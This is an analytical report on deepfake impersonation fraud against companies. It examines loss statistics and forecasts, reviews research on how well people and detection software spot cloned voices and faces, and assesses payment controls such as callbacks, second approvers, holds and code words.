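Suppose that half of the FBI's $30.3 million was lost to deepfakes, that companies reported half of the money they lost to deepfakes, and that they recognised the deepfake behind half of the money they reported. The true figure would be about $61 million. If the three shares were 90%, 20% and 10%, it would be about $1.4 billion. Nobody has measured these shares, so the FBI's figure is compatible with both totals.

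Some organisations count attempts and others count losses. A count of attempts would include the New York investment firm that stopped a $2.85 million transfer, but UK Finance's figures would not, because they include only cases where money was lost.

Some loss figures also include money that banks later recover. UK Finance, for example, publishes gross losses. On that basis, the Singapore company that recovered its entire $499,000 payment in 2025 would still be counted as losing $499,000.

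Combining sources can count the same theft twice. The National Anti-Scam Centre added up payment redirection losses from four organisations and then subtracted the duplicates it could find:

12.2 + 114.7 + 41.1 + 11.6 − 12.8 = A$166.8 million

The two largest numbers come from a police reporting site and from an exchange that collects data from banks. The centre warned that some losses were probably still counted in both. If every loss in the banks' data also appeared in the police data, the true total would be A$125.7 million.

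### Deloitte's $40 billion forecast

The most widely quoted figure is a 2024 forecast by Deloitte, an accounting and consulting firm. Deloitte predicted that generative AI, which produces text, images, audio and video, could enable US fraud losses to reach $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023.

Deloitte's figure of $12.3 billion for 2023 seems to cover many kinds of crime, though many people have taken the forecast to be about fraud committed with AI. Deloitte started from the 26 types of crime in the FBI's annual report, which include ransomware, stolen credit cards and threats of violence. The FBI's 2023 losses for all 26 add up to $12.35 billion. The Daily Hodl (2024), a cryptocurrency news site, described the $12.3 billion as "fraud from generative AI". Satish Lalchand, who co-wrote the forecast, described the 2023 figure as US fraud losses in general, according to Equipment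 Finance News' *Under attack*, though the amount there was $12.5 billion.

The $40 billion figure is therefore best read as a forecast of all reported internet crime losses if criminals adopt generative AI quickly. Deepfake fraud against companies would be a small part of that total.

To make the forecast, Deloitte's fraud specialists gave each type of crime a score for its exposure to generative AI. They then assumed a growth rate for each type in a conservative, a base and an aggressive scenario. Deloitte's published note on the method does not include the scores or the growth rates, so outsiders cannot check them. The Daily Hodl gave the base forecast as $30 billion, which suggests that the $40 billion comes from the aggressive scenario. The published growth rate of 32% a year doesn't quite produce it either:

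$12.3 billion × 1.32⁴ ≈ $37.3 billion

Deloitte's forecast has so far been about right for internet crime as a whole. The FBI recorded $20.9 billion in losses in 2025. Growth of 32% a year would have brought the total to $21.4 billion, and steady growth towards $30 billion would have brought it to $19.2 billion. The forecast's accuracy doesn't mean AI caused the increase. Nearly half of the growth since 2023 came from investment scams, and the FBI labelled only about 4% of all losses in 2025 as AI-related.

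The forecast looks much less accurate for the category that includes CEO fraud. In its aggressive scenario, Deloitte estimated that email fraud using generative AI could cost $11.5 billion by 2027. Total losses to business email compromise, with or without AI, would have to almost double in 2026 and again in 2027 to reach that figure. They fell 6% in 2024 and rose 10% in 2025.

Deloitte advises banks on fraud, and its article containing the forecast urges them to spend more on fraud teams, training and outside technology. Deloitte therefore had a commercial reason to lead with the largest number, though that doesn't make the forecast wrong. A later Deloitte forecast used different data, from the US Federal Trade Commission, and covered only scams in which victims authorise the payment. In its baseline scenario, losses rise from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028, which is about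 16% a year, half the rate in the earlier forecast.

### Counts from companies that sell protection

Deloitte also repeated a claim that deepfake incidents in financial technology rose 700% in 2023. Deloitte cited the Wall Street Journal, but the number appears to come from Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks. A 700% rise means eight times as many incidents, which could be from 10 to 80 or from 10,000 to 80,000.

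Sumsub's customers use its software to check people who open accounts online, so its incidents would mostly be fake faces or documents shown to a computer. A call to an employee from a fake chief executive doesn't go through such a check. The figure is some evidence that criminals were trying more deepfakes on identity checks, but it doesn't measure how much money companies lost. Sumsub benefits if banks find the number alarming. It may also have found more fakes because its software improved or it gained customers.

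BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud detection to banks, co-sponsored the UK Finance report and wrote one of its forewords. In the foreword, they reported that scam attempts rose 62% in 2025, based on BioCatch data from nine British financial institutions. They also warned of deepfakes, but the 62% figure covers all kinds of scams.

In the same report, confirmed cases in which victims authorised a payment rose by only 7%, and cases of CEO fraud fell by 29%. If attempts rose 62% across the country, the share that succeeded must have fallen by about a third (1.07 ÷ 1.62 = 0.66). But BioCatch and UK Finance used data from different sets of banks, and BioCatch may define a scam attempt more broadly.

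### The alleged $129 million compared with annual losses

The alleged scheme ran from July 2024 to February 2026, or 20 months counting both the first and the last. If the group stole at a steady pace, the annual amount would be:

$129 million ÷ 20 × 12 = $77.4 million

That equals 2.5% of the $3.05 billion in business email compromise losses that the FBI recorded in 2025. This is a large share for a single group, but stopping the group completely would barely have changed the national total.

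The comparison is less exact because some of the victims were not American. Leaving out the British financial technology company reduces the share to 2.3%. The five American companies whose losses prosecutors itemised lost only $20.4 million, or 0.4% of the annual US figure assuming the same steady pace. Prosecutors have not publicly said where the victims of the remaining $97 million were based, so the true share for American victims is probably between 0.4% and 2.3%. The FBI's total isn't purely American either, because IC3 accepts complaints from abroad.

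At $77.4 million a year, this one group would have stolen about two and a half times the $30.3 million that the FBI counted in all AI-related complaints of business email compromise in 2025. The six itemised losses average $5.3 million, and the FBI's total could include at most five losses of that size.

Several explanations are possible. Victims may have been abroad, or may have reported the theft without mentioning AI. Some companies may have reported it to an FBI field office instead of IC3. The FBI warns that its ransomware figures miss such reports, and the same is probably true of other crimes. The group may also have stolen most of the money in 2024 or early 2026. Finally, many of the thefts may not have involved a deepfake, in which case the victims had no reason to mention AI.

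The British figures are also hard to reconcile. The financial technology company allegedly lost $11.6 million, more than the $7.4 million that UK Finance recorded for all CEO fraud in 2025. Its bank may have confirmed the loss in 2024 or 2026, put it in another category, or not belonged to UK Finance. Because one theft can be larger than a country's official total for the year, a sharp rise or fall in that total may reflect only a few cases.

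The A$190 million in the Information Age headline is more than the total Australians reported losing to payment redirection in 2025, though none of the known victims of the deepfake thefts is Australian.

### Are losses growing?

Official figures to the end of 2025 show no surge in the kinds of fraud that would include deepfakes of chief executives. US losses to business email compromise rose 3.4% between 2023 and 2025, less than inflation. In Britain, cases of CEO fraud have fallen every year since 2021, from 461 to 197. Australia's losses to payment redirection rose by less than 10%.

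Australian losses to scams that began with a phone call also fell, from A$107.2 million to A$72.5 million in 2025, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's analysis of Scamwatch reports. If cheap voice cloning had made phone scams much more effective, one might have expected these losses to rise. However, most reports to Scamwatch come from individuals, and fraud against companies often starts with an email.

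A large increase in deepfake fraud could still be hidden in these totals. If the $30.3 million in the FBI count were accurate and then quadrupled, annual losses from business email compromise would rise by $91 million, or 3%. Those losses fell by $177 million in 2024 and rose by $276 million in 2025, so a change of that size would not stand out. Fraudsters may also be replacing older tricks with deepfakes, and the totals would stay the same if a group switched from emails to cloned voices and stole the same amount.

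Individual cases are firmer evidence, but they only establish a minimum. Arup alone lost $25.6 million in 2024, so companies worldwide have lost at least tens of millions of dollars to frauds involving deepfakes. That minimum could rise considerably if a trial established which thefts in the alleged New York scheme involved deepfakes.

The FBI's AI count covers only one year so far, so it cannot show a trend. If the FBI repeats the count for 2026, it will probably publish the result in spring 2027. But a higher number could mean either that criminals used more deepfakes or that more victims thought to mention AI, perhaps after reading about cases like this one.

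## Can people or software recognise a fake voice or face during a call?

Neither people nor software can reliably recognise a fake voice or face during a call. In most listening experiments, people recognise about 60% to 70% of synthetic voices and mistake many real voices for fakes. Detection software does better on familiar kinds of fakes but often fails on newer ones and on compressed audio, and a live call may involve both.

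### Sounding like the boss and sounding human

An employee who answers a call that appears to come from the chief executive might wonder whether the voice sounds like the chief executive, or whether it is human at all. The answers can differ, since a cloned voice can resemble the chief executive's but sound slightly mechanical. Even a human voice could belong to a good impressionist.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested the two judgments separately. They used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 people and recruited 604 listeners online. Half of the listeners heard pairs of short clips and judged whether both had the same speaker. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they answered "same" about 80% of the time. The typical listener gave that answer for only 11% of pairs from two different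 people with similar voices, which shows that listeners weren't simply answering "same" to everything.

The other listeners heard one clip at a time and decided whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, when guessing would give 50%. So the clones were more convincing as imitations of a particular person than as human voices. The listeners who compared pairs didn't know that any of the voices were synthetic, which makes their task more like an ordinary phone call.

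Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners could barely tell clones from real voices. Fifty people in the UK each judged 40 real voices and 40 clones of them, all reading a single sentence. They called 62% of the real voices human, and 58% of the clones. Psychologists summarise such results with a score called d-prime:

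d′ = z(share of real voices called human) − z(share of clones called human)

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. The two shares here give a score of 0.305 − 0.202 ≈ 0.10. A score of 0 means the listener can't tell real voices from fake ones, and someone who was right about 75% of each would score 1.35.

A repeat of the experiment with 50 new listeners also included synthetic voices that didn't copy anyone. The listeners called 39% of these human, compared with 70% of the clones and 72% of the real voices. Copying a real speaker apparently makes a synthetic voice sound much more lifelike.

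Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from all the clips, which may have made the task harder. In Barrington and colleagues' experiment, the only six clips that everyone judged correctly were real ones that included such sounds.

The largest listening experiment so far suggests that people have become more suspicious without getting better at spotting fakes. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players of an online game that used fakes from 138 systems. Players recognised 71.2% of the fakes, about the same as in a similar game in 2021 (72.9%), but accuracy on real recordings fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Fakes from commercial services were the hardest to spot. Players recognised 61.3% of them, almost the same as Barrington and colleagues' figure for ElevenLabs.

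Training seems to help only a little. Müller and Choong's game revealed the answer after each clip, and accuracy rose from 67% in a player's first five rounds to 71% among those who had played more than 15. Accuracy levelled off after about 20 rounds, and some of the increase may have come from weaker players giving up. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but didn't improve their judgments. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) concludes that listening alone is not enough to detect fake voices reliably in realistic conditions.

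### Fake faces and familiar people

Results for video vary more, partly because researchers use different kinds of fakes. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) correctly identified 72% of deepfake videos and 79% of real ones. They were equally confident about both, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

Fakes from newer video generators are harder to recognise. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed silent five-second clips to an estimated 118 people, mostly students at technical universities. The participants recognised 52.6% of fakes from recent video generators and 76.0% of real clips. They called only 25.2% of the most convincing generator's clips fake, which is close to the 24.0% of real clips they called fake.

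These generators are poorly suited to a live call. Three of them took between 3 and 33 minutes to make each clip on a data-centre chip. A fraudster could still use such a clip in a prepared meeting like the one at Arup. Live impostors rely on faster face swaps. Shykula and colleagues' participants recognised 69% of clips as fake when they came from one of the face-swap programs that Firc and colleagues later tested live. They recognised 43% of clips from another face-swap tool, but gave only 46 answers for it.

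Knowing the person may not protect an employee from being fooled by a deepfake. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake—And Neither Can Your Brain Nor Eyes*, Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026) showed 24 people 104 silent clips and asked whether each one showed a particular person, without mentioning deepfakes beforehand. Participants said yes to 31.9% of deepfakes of celebrities they knew, 20.4% of deepfakes of people they had just seen for the first time, and 7.7% of clips of real look-alikes.

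Familiarity doesn't seem to have made participants less accurate overall. Their accuracy was slightly higher for celebrities (79.2%) than for people they had just seen (75.7%), and they also accepted more of the genuine celebrity clips (90.4% compared with 71.8%). They may have been more willing to accept a familiar face as real. An employee with the same tendency would be more likely to accept both the real boss and a fake one. Arisoy and colleagues also considered whether the celebrity fakes were better made.

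There is less evidence about familiar voices. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 earlier experiments on synthetic speech. In one, people who knew a university professor recognised a clone of the professor's voice as fake only 37% of the time.

### How a call from the boss differs from an experiment

None of these experiments had a fake boss ring an employee and ask for money. Most participants knew that some clips were fake, and judging them was their only task. Barrington and colleagues warned that people on real calls may pay less attention to the voice and so be easier to fool. An employee may also be expecting the call. In the alleged New York scheme, an email about the deal usually came first.

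Gohsen and colleagues tested the effect of distraction by asking 30 people to judge real and cloned newsreaders, sometimes while doing a simple memory task. The task did not generally reduce their accuracy. But it was a mild distraction, and an urgent order from a chief executive might have a different effect.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic material, the opening lines of scam calls about topics such as tax and bank fraud. Its 22 participants were right only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. However, the 16 clips featured only two synthetic voices and two human speakers, so one or two misleading voices could explain the low score. The synthetic voices were also generic, so the experiment didn't test whether people would accept a copy of someone they knew.

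Suspicion may not stop a payment either. Bhatti and colleagues cite earlier research on phone scams in which people often did what the caller wanted despite expressing doubts.

In other ways, a real call could be easier to judge, because it lasts longer than five seconds and the employee can ask questions. Barrington and colleagues found that listeners did better with longer clips and unscripted speech. In a small follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 76.7% for unscripted clips and 56.7% for scripted ones. The researchers therefore suggested asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions.

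That advice may work less well against live voice conversion, which keeps much of a human speaker's timing. Barrington and colleagues' clones were text-to-speech, so software had to generate the rhythm of an unscripted answer.

### What detection software looks for

A detector is usually a neural network trained on many recordings labelled real or fake. It scores each new recording, and its operator chooses how high the score must be to raise an alarm. Lowering that threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine calls.

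Many detectors search for traces left by the software that made the fake. In video, these include a visible seam around a swapped face and skin texture that changes unnaturally between frames. In audio, the balance of frequencies may be slightly wrong in ways people don't notice.

Other detectors compare things that should match. *SAVe* (2026) looks for visual faults and for mismatches between the face and the sound, such as lips that stay open during a "p". *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) uses the direction of the caller's gaze during a live two-person conversation. It reports 82.5% accuracy against two live deepfake methods, but a squint might cause a false alarm.

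A genuine recording also contains evidence of the equipment and room used to make it. Small differences between pixels give each camera sensor its own faint, fixed pattern, which is left in the video, although compression removes much of it. A microphone picks up the echo of the room. A live face swap has no camera of its own and normally reaches the call through a virtual camera, a program that the computer treats as a webcam. Meeting software could look for virtual cameras, but some people use them for legitimate reasons, such as adding slides to their video.

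Speaker recognition software checks whether a voice matches earlier recordings of a person, not whether it is fake, and a good clone is designed to match. According to *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios*, these systems perform much worse on cloned voices, so an investigator has to rule out cloning before relying on a match.

A good detector can easily outperform people on recorded clips. Müller and Choong's detector correctly classified 94.5% of the clips in their game, although its accuracy fell to 83.7% on clips from one family of recent speech generators. They trained it partly on unpublished recordings, so outsiders can't tell how similar those were to the clips in the game. Müller works for Resemble AI, which sells voice cloning and deepfake detection.

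### Why detectors fail on new fakes and compressed calls

Researchers often measure detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real recording. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100%, and one that guesses has an AUC of 50%.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) gave early evidence that detectors with high laboratory scores may do worse elsewhere. It tested them on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had shared online or submitted to a detection service in 2024. The AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better but were less accurate than human forensic analysts. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), from a team that has built its own detector, reports that none of the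 commercial detectors reached 90% accuracy.

A benchmark published by Shykula and colleagues in September 2026 shows that detectors still do worse on newer video. They tested nine detectors trained on an older collection of face manipulations. One fell from 94.3% on an earlier benchmark to 49.8% on the new clips, no better than guessing. The best of the nine fell from 89.9% to 69.7%. Two of the researchers behind the benchmark had helped develop that detector, so they had no obvious reason to make the test unfairly hard for it.

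These videos were entirely generated, not live face swaps, so the scores don't show how the detectors would perform on a call. A detector's score can also depend heavily on the videos it was trained on. When Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from one newer generator, its score on another company's videos rose from 66.5% to 96.8%. Retraining on a different generator lowered the average score. A detection company would therefore have to keep collecting new fakes, and even then some updates might not help.

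A detector can fail because it has learned an incidental difference between the real and fake recordings in its training set. If all the fakes were slightly quieter, for example, it could score well by measuring loudness and then miss a loud fake. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites research attributing much of the apparent progress in detection to such shortcuts.

Compression also makes fakes harder to detect. Phone networks and meeting apps save bandwidth by discarding details that people barely notice, and those details may include the traces a detector needs. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026) tested a fairly simple audio detector at the threshold where it missed fakes and flagged real speech at the same rate. That error rate rose from 9.5% to 23.5% when the test recordings had gone through forms of compression absent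 from the detector's training. The error rate of a version using only four measurements of the voice rose less, from 17.0% to 22.9%.

Some newer apps compress speech with a neural network, which rebuilds the voice at the other end. This can leave genuine speech with some of the same traces as a deepfake. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) warns that a detector might therefore flag a genuine voice message as fake.

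Software must also detect a fake within seconds during a live call. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, examined 13 widely cited benchmarks and found that none tested live or streaming conditions. Of the 389 research papers Raza matched to a specific threat, 71% concerned manipulated video of public figures, and none dealt mainly with detection during a live call. Raza was arguing for a change in research priorities and had drawn few papers from security conferences, where some of this work may appear. Still, because the standard tests don't include live calls, it is hard to know how well a product would detect a fake chief executive on one.

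### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detector would produce mostly false alarms if fake calls were rare. Suppose a company receives 10,000 calls, of which 10 are fake, and its detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of real calls:

fakes caught = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms = 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200

The company would catch 9 or 10 of the fakes, but only about 4.5% of its alarms would be correct (9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 200)). A less accurate test would do much worse. The table applies two of the error rates reported above to the same 10,000 calls.

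| Test | Fakes caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector in the example | 9.5 | 200 | 4.5% |
| Sukhdeve and colleagues' larger detector, compressed speech | 7.7 | 2,348 | 0.3% |
| Barrington and colleagues' listeners | 6.1 | 3,257 | 0.2% |

Employees would raise far fewer false alarms than the last row shows, but they would probably miss more fakes too. The listeners in the experiment knew that some voices were synthetic, whereas an employee normally assumes that a caller is genuine.

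The usual reply is that a company can treat an alarm as a reason for a quick second check, such as a callback to a number it already holds, rather than as proof of a fake. If each check took five minutes, checking all 209 or so alarms would take about 17 hours. Preventing a single theft as large as those itemised in the New York case would easily justify that time. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for recorded instructions, in which software scans them and a person verifies any it flags.

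This works only if employees keep making the checks. After dozens of false alarms, they might start to ignore the warnings, particularly when the caller is senior and in a hurry. They might also trust a call more because the detector raised no alarm, although it would still miss one fake in 20.

Using the detector on fewer calls would reduce the false alarms. If all 10 fakes were among 200 calls requesting urgent payments, the detector would raise about four false alarms, and 71% of its alarms would be correct. But a company with only 200 such calls could check every one, including any fake the detector missed. Detection software is more useful where a company has too many calls to check individually.

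### Asking the caller to do something difficult

An employee or a program can try to provoke faults in a fake instead of just watching for them. Asking the caller to turn sideways or cover one eye can expose a face swap that looks convincing from the front. It should also expose a prepared video, so it might have revealed the Arup fraud if that meeting was prerecorded.

Firc and colleagues tested this with their six volunteers in 108 live sessions, 36 of them genuine and 72 with a face swap. Each volunteer sat still for two seconds and then made a random series of movements, usually about six. A standard detector, which the researchers had not retrained for these face swaps, achieved an AUC of 87.8% while the volunteers were still and 98.8% when the researchers averaged its scores across the movements.

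Detection scores were better against both programs when people turned or leaned their heads than when they sat still, though with so few people the difference could be due to chance. Smiles and other expressions made no clear difference. Covering part of the face made detection worse against the program that can keep a hand visible, lowering the AUC from 91.0% to 84.0%.

The complete system, which also checked whether the volunteers made each movement in time, let through 2 of the 72 fakes and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions. If it rejected the same share of a company's 9,990 genuine calls, it would produce 1,110 false alarms. The researchers left out sessions that timed out and didn't record how many there were, so the true error rates could differ.

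These results come from software analysing the video, and a person watching the same movements might not notice the faults. Employees might also be reluctant to ask a chief executive to lean sideways and cover an eye. A company could reduce the embarrassment by having the meeting software prompt everyone to do it.

None of this helps on audio calls, where much of the alleged New York fraud may have taken place. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* suggests asking a caller to repeat a random phrase. This could defeat clips prepared in advance, but someone using live voice conversion could say the phrase in the fake voice.

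### Why tips about blinking go out of date

In 2018, researchers at the University at Albany noticed that people in deepfakes rarely blinked, probably because the software had learned from photographs in which nearly everyone's eyes were open. Watching for blinks became popular advice, but developers soon produced fakes that blinked. In a live face swap, the software can copy the caller's blinks. In July 2025, *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* still recommended checks based on blinking and head turns. Firc and colleagues cite earlier work showing that checking for movement alone is not enough.

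A tip for spotting fakes describes a fault in the software available when someone wrote it. Once the fault is widely known, developers have a reason to fix it, often just to make a better product. Covering the face with a hand may be becoming less effective as a test for the same reason. Firc and colleagues noted that an earlier study, which used face-swap software from 2022, had reported that it worked.

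Tips about voices have similar problems. Participants in Bhatti and colleagues' study took pauses and filler words as signs of a human speaker, but the researchers had also written each "um" into the scripts for the synthetic voices. In Barrington and colleagues' experiment, the least accurate listeners were more likely than the most accurate ones to rely heavily on breathing. An outdated tip can also falsely reassure an employee, who may see the caller blink and stop looking for other signs of fraud.

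*CallShield* (2026) describes a test that relies on a secret key the two parties' devices share before the call, not on how the caller looks or sounds. During the call, one device hides a random 64-bit number in the audio, and the other uses the key to calculate the correct reply. A fraudster without the key can't produce that reply, however good the clone, and a recording of an earlier call fails because the number is new each time. The system sends 25 bits a second, so transmitting the number alone takes about 2.6 seconds.

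A correct reply confirms that the other device has the key, but not who is using it. Both parties must also have installed the software and exchanged a key beforehand. A chief executive and a finance department could do that, but an employee would have no shared key with an outside lawyer they had never spoken to. In the alleged New York scheme, the supposed lawyer gave the payment instructions.

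## What stops a fraudulent payment, and what can be done once it has been sent?

The most dependable payment checks do not require anyone to recognise a fake voice or face. An employee can ring the chief executive back, ask a colleague to approve the payment, confirm the receiving account separately, wait before paying someone new, or ask the caller a question only the real person could answer. If the money goes out anyway, the company has to get a bank to freeze it before the thieves move it on. The company usually bears any remaining loss.

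### What finance staff think of the common checks

The Association for Financial Professionals, a US body for corporate finance staff, surveys organisations about payment fraud every year. In its latest survey, AFP (2026) asked 465 finance professionals which controls they used against business email compromise and how effective they thought each was.

| Control | Organisations using it | Rated effective or very effective |
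|---|---|---|
| Rules for verifying changes to invoices, bank details and contacts | 96% | 91% |
| Callback to the payee on a number from official records | 94% | 94% |
| Senior sign-off above a set amount | 94% | 84% |
| Ban on starting payments from emails and similar messages | 91% | 88% |
| Passcode known only to the two parties | 42% | 78% |

These ratings are opinions, not measured effects. Almost every organisation uses the first four controls, so there are few organisations without them to compare against. Deepfakes probably had little influence on the ratings, since only 7% of the organisations that experienced fraud reported a deepfake attempt. The callback in the survey goes to the company receiving the money, but to stop CEO fraud, an employee needs to call the executive who supposedly gave the order.

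### Callback

In a callback, the employee hangs up and calls the executive on a number the company already holds. Even a perfect voice clone can't help the fraudster then, because the call goes to the real executive. The Singapore Police Force's *Joint Advisory on Scams Involving Digital Manipulation* (2025) tells businesses to verify urgent transfer orders directly through established channels. In an alert that December, the FBI (2025) advised people to check a familiar person's new number through a contact they had already confirmed.

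A callback fails if the employee rings a number that came with the request. One respondent to the AFP survey described staff doing this to confirm a client's new bank details. The company avoided a loss only because its system recorded the new details incorrectly and the false account couldn't accept the wire transfer the company sent later. A callback can also fail if a thief has taken over the executive's phone number or changed it in the staff directory.

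A callback takes a few minutes, or longer if the executive is on a plane. Arup's employee contacted headquarters only after making all 15 transfers. Checking with headquarters before the first transfer would probably have saved the company $25.6 million.

### A second approver

Even after fraudsters persuade one employee, anyone else who must approve the payment can still stop it. The back office in New York stopped a $2.85 million transfer at this stage. U.S. Bank advises its business customers to require two approvals for critical transactions.

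A second approver helps only if they judge the payment independently. In 2014 an employee at Medidata, a New York software company, received emails in the president's name about a secret acquisition and a call from a supposed lawyer. The employee replied that two colleagues would have to approve the transfer. The fraudsters then emailed all three in the president's name, both colleagues approved, and Medidata sent $4.8 million. At Fideuram, the fraudsters likewise prepared the head of finance to expect the chairman's request.

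False paperwork can mislead several approvers. Another AFP respondent reported that a fraudster took over a supplier's email account and sent invoices that went through every normal approval step. An approver should therefore check the request against evidence from someone other than the requester, such as a contract held by the legal department.

Requiring a second person's approval takes up a colleague's time and slows the payment. Small companies may struggle to follow the rule because the only other person who can approve a payment may be the executive whom the fraudster is imitating. Larger companies often apply it only to payments above a threshold, which a fraudster can avoid by asking for several smaller payments. A limit on the daily total to each new payee would prevent this.

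### Confirming the receiving account

A real executive can also pass on a fraudulent order in good faith. Fideuram's chairman requested the transfers himself, so he would have confirmed them if called back. A call to the law firm's switchboard would probably have exposed the fraud.

Brinsa recommends that someone who wasn't on the call confirm the bank account, using information the callers didn't supply. For an acquisition, that person could check the account against the signed contract and call the seller or law firm on a published number. This check works even if the deal is genuine and only the bank details are false.

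Checking a payee is less reliable when the company has never dealt with it before, because there may be no trusted number or earlier payment to consult. The company could also confirm the wrong business if the fraudster has registered one under a familiar name, as Rimasauskas did with Quanta. Checking a foreign payee properly may take a day or more.

### A delay for new payees

Some companies hold the first payment to a new account for a day or two. The delay gives the employee time to reconsider and colleagues time to notice the fraud. It also weakens the fraudster's usual claim that the money must go out within hours.

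At Medidata, a colleague noticed a suspicious reply address two days after the first transfer, when the fraudsters asked for more money. A three-day hold might have saved the $4.8 million, but only if the fraudsters had still made the second request during the hold. The AFP report recommends allowing more time before payments and examining emergency ones closely, but its published highlights include no figures on how much a delay helps.

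Holding $2.7 million for a day costs about $370 in interest at 5% a year. Missing the deadline for a genuine acquisition could cost far more, so companies will want an exception for emergencies, and fraudsters will claim an emergency to get around the hold. A fraudster can also send the account details several days early and wait for the hold to expire, so the delay does little unless someone uses the time to check the request.

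### Code words and the question at Ferrari

In July 2024 a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) reports that the sender mentioned a big acquisition, promised a nondisclosure agreement and asked for "utmost discretion". The phone number and the photograph of Vigna were both unfamiliar.

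In the live call that followed, the caller convincingly imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent. The caller said the new number was for a confidential matter, a deal with possible complications involving China that required a currency transaction. The executive, already suspicious, noticed slightly mechanical intonation. He apologised, said he needed to identify the caller, and asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier. The caller hung up.

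Lepido relied on unnamed people familiar with the call, and Ferrari declined to comment. If the account is accurate, the question confirmed a suspicion the executive already had. He might not have asked it if the voice had been perfect and the number familiar.

The question worked because the answer was recent and private. A question about Vigna's birthplace would have been much weaker, and so would the question about the book if he had recommended it in an interview or in an email that the fraudsters had read. Many finance employees have never had a private conversation with the chief executive that they could ask about. A real executive may also forget the answer, so a wrong answer should lead to a callback rather than an accusation.

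An agreed code word solves some of these problems because it works even if the two people don't know each other well. The FBI recommends one for families. In a company, the word has to stay out of emails, and people should replace it after using it on a call that someone else might have heard. Both methods cost almost nothing, but setting up a code word for every pair of callers would be harder than keeping one reliable list of phone numbers.

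### Taking a $2.7 million request through the checks

Suppose a finance manager at a US manufacturer gets an email at 10 am on Tuesday, apparently from the chief executive, about a secret acquisition. On a video call, a perfect imitation of the chief executive refers the manager to a lawyer. The lawyer asks for $2.7 million by 3 pm, payable to a new account in Slovakia.

| Check | How it would stop the payment | How the payment could still get through |
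|---|---|---|
| Personal question | The caller can't say what the two discussed over lunch last week | The manager hardly knows the chief executive |
| Callback | The real chief executive answers and has never heard of the deal | The manager rings the number in the email |
| Account confirmation | The law firm's switchboard reaches the real lawyer, who knows nothing about it | The manager relies on the lawyer's emailed confirmation |
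| Second approver | The treasurer finds no contract or board approval | The treasurer accepts the manager's word |
| 24-hour hold | The money is still in the company's account on Wednesday morning | Nobody uses the time to ask questions |

Using several checks helps most if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the callback fails 20% of the time, and account confirmation and the second approver each fail 30% of the time. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that the payment gets past all three is:

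0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 1.8%

But a fraudster may persuade the manager to skip every check. If that happens in one case in ten, the chance becomes:

0.1 + (0.9 × 0.018) = 11.6%

These rates are invented, but they illustrate why a persuasive reason for secrecy can matter more than the quality of any one check. Suppose the bank's payment system won't release the money without a second person's login. The manager can no longer skip that check, and the chance falls to:

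(0.1 × 0.3) + (0.9 × 0.018) = 4.6%

### Why secrecy and rank defeat written rules

A written rule is weak against someone who seems to have the authority to waive it. An employee may know that every large payment needs a callback and still assume that the chief executive can make an exception. The fraudster's demand for secrecy also makes checking seem wrong.

The employee may also worry that delaying a real order will anger the boss that afternoon, while the chance that the boss's familiar voice is fake may seem remote. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving Impersonation Of Companies’ Senior Executives On WhatAapp* (2026) reports at least 10 cases since January 2025, with losses of at least S$13.5 million (roughly US$10 million). Some may have happened before the police issued their advice in March 2025, but others probably happened afterward.

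A company can state that nobody, including the chief executive, can waive the checks on payments. It can also name someone in the legal department whom employees may always consult about a confidential deal. An employee who has signed a nondisclosure agreement would then still have someone to ask, and an order not to consult that person would be a warning sign.

Brinsa argues that employees who hold a payment should be able to count on the company's support "even if the caller really is the boss". Employees would be more likely to believe this if the chief executive promised it in writing beforehand and then thanked the first person who rang back. Practice may also help, and U.S. Bank suggests simulating suspicious phone calls so that employees can rehearse a safe response.

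In the AFP survey, 35% of organisations dismissed employees who repeatedly failed simulated phishing tests or opened phishing emails. Only 61% rated this effective or very effective, the lowest score for any control in the survey. The threat of dismissal might make some employees more careful, but it may also make them hesitate to report a bad payment, and the delay could give the thieves time to move the money.

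### Can the bank check the name on the account?

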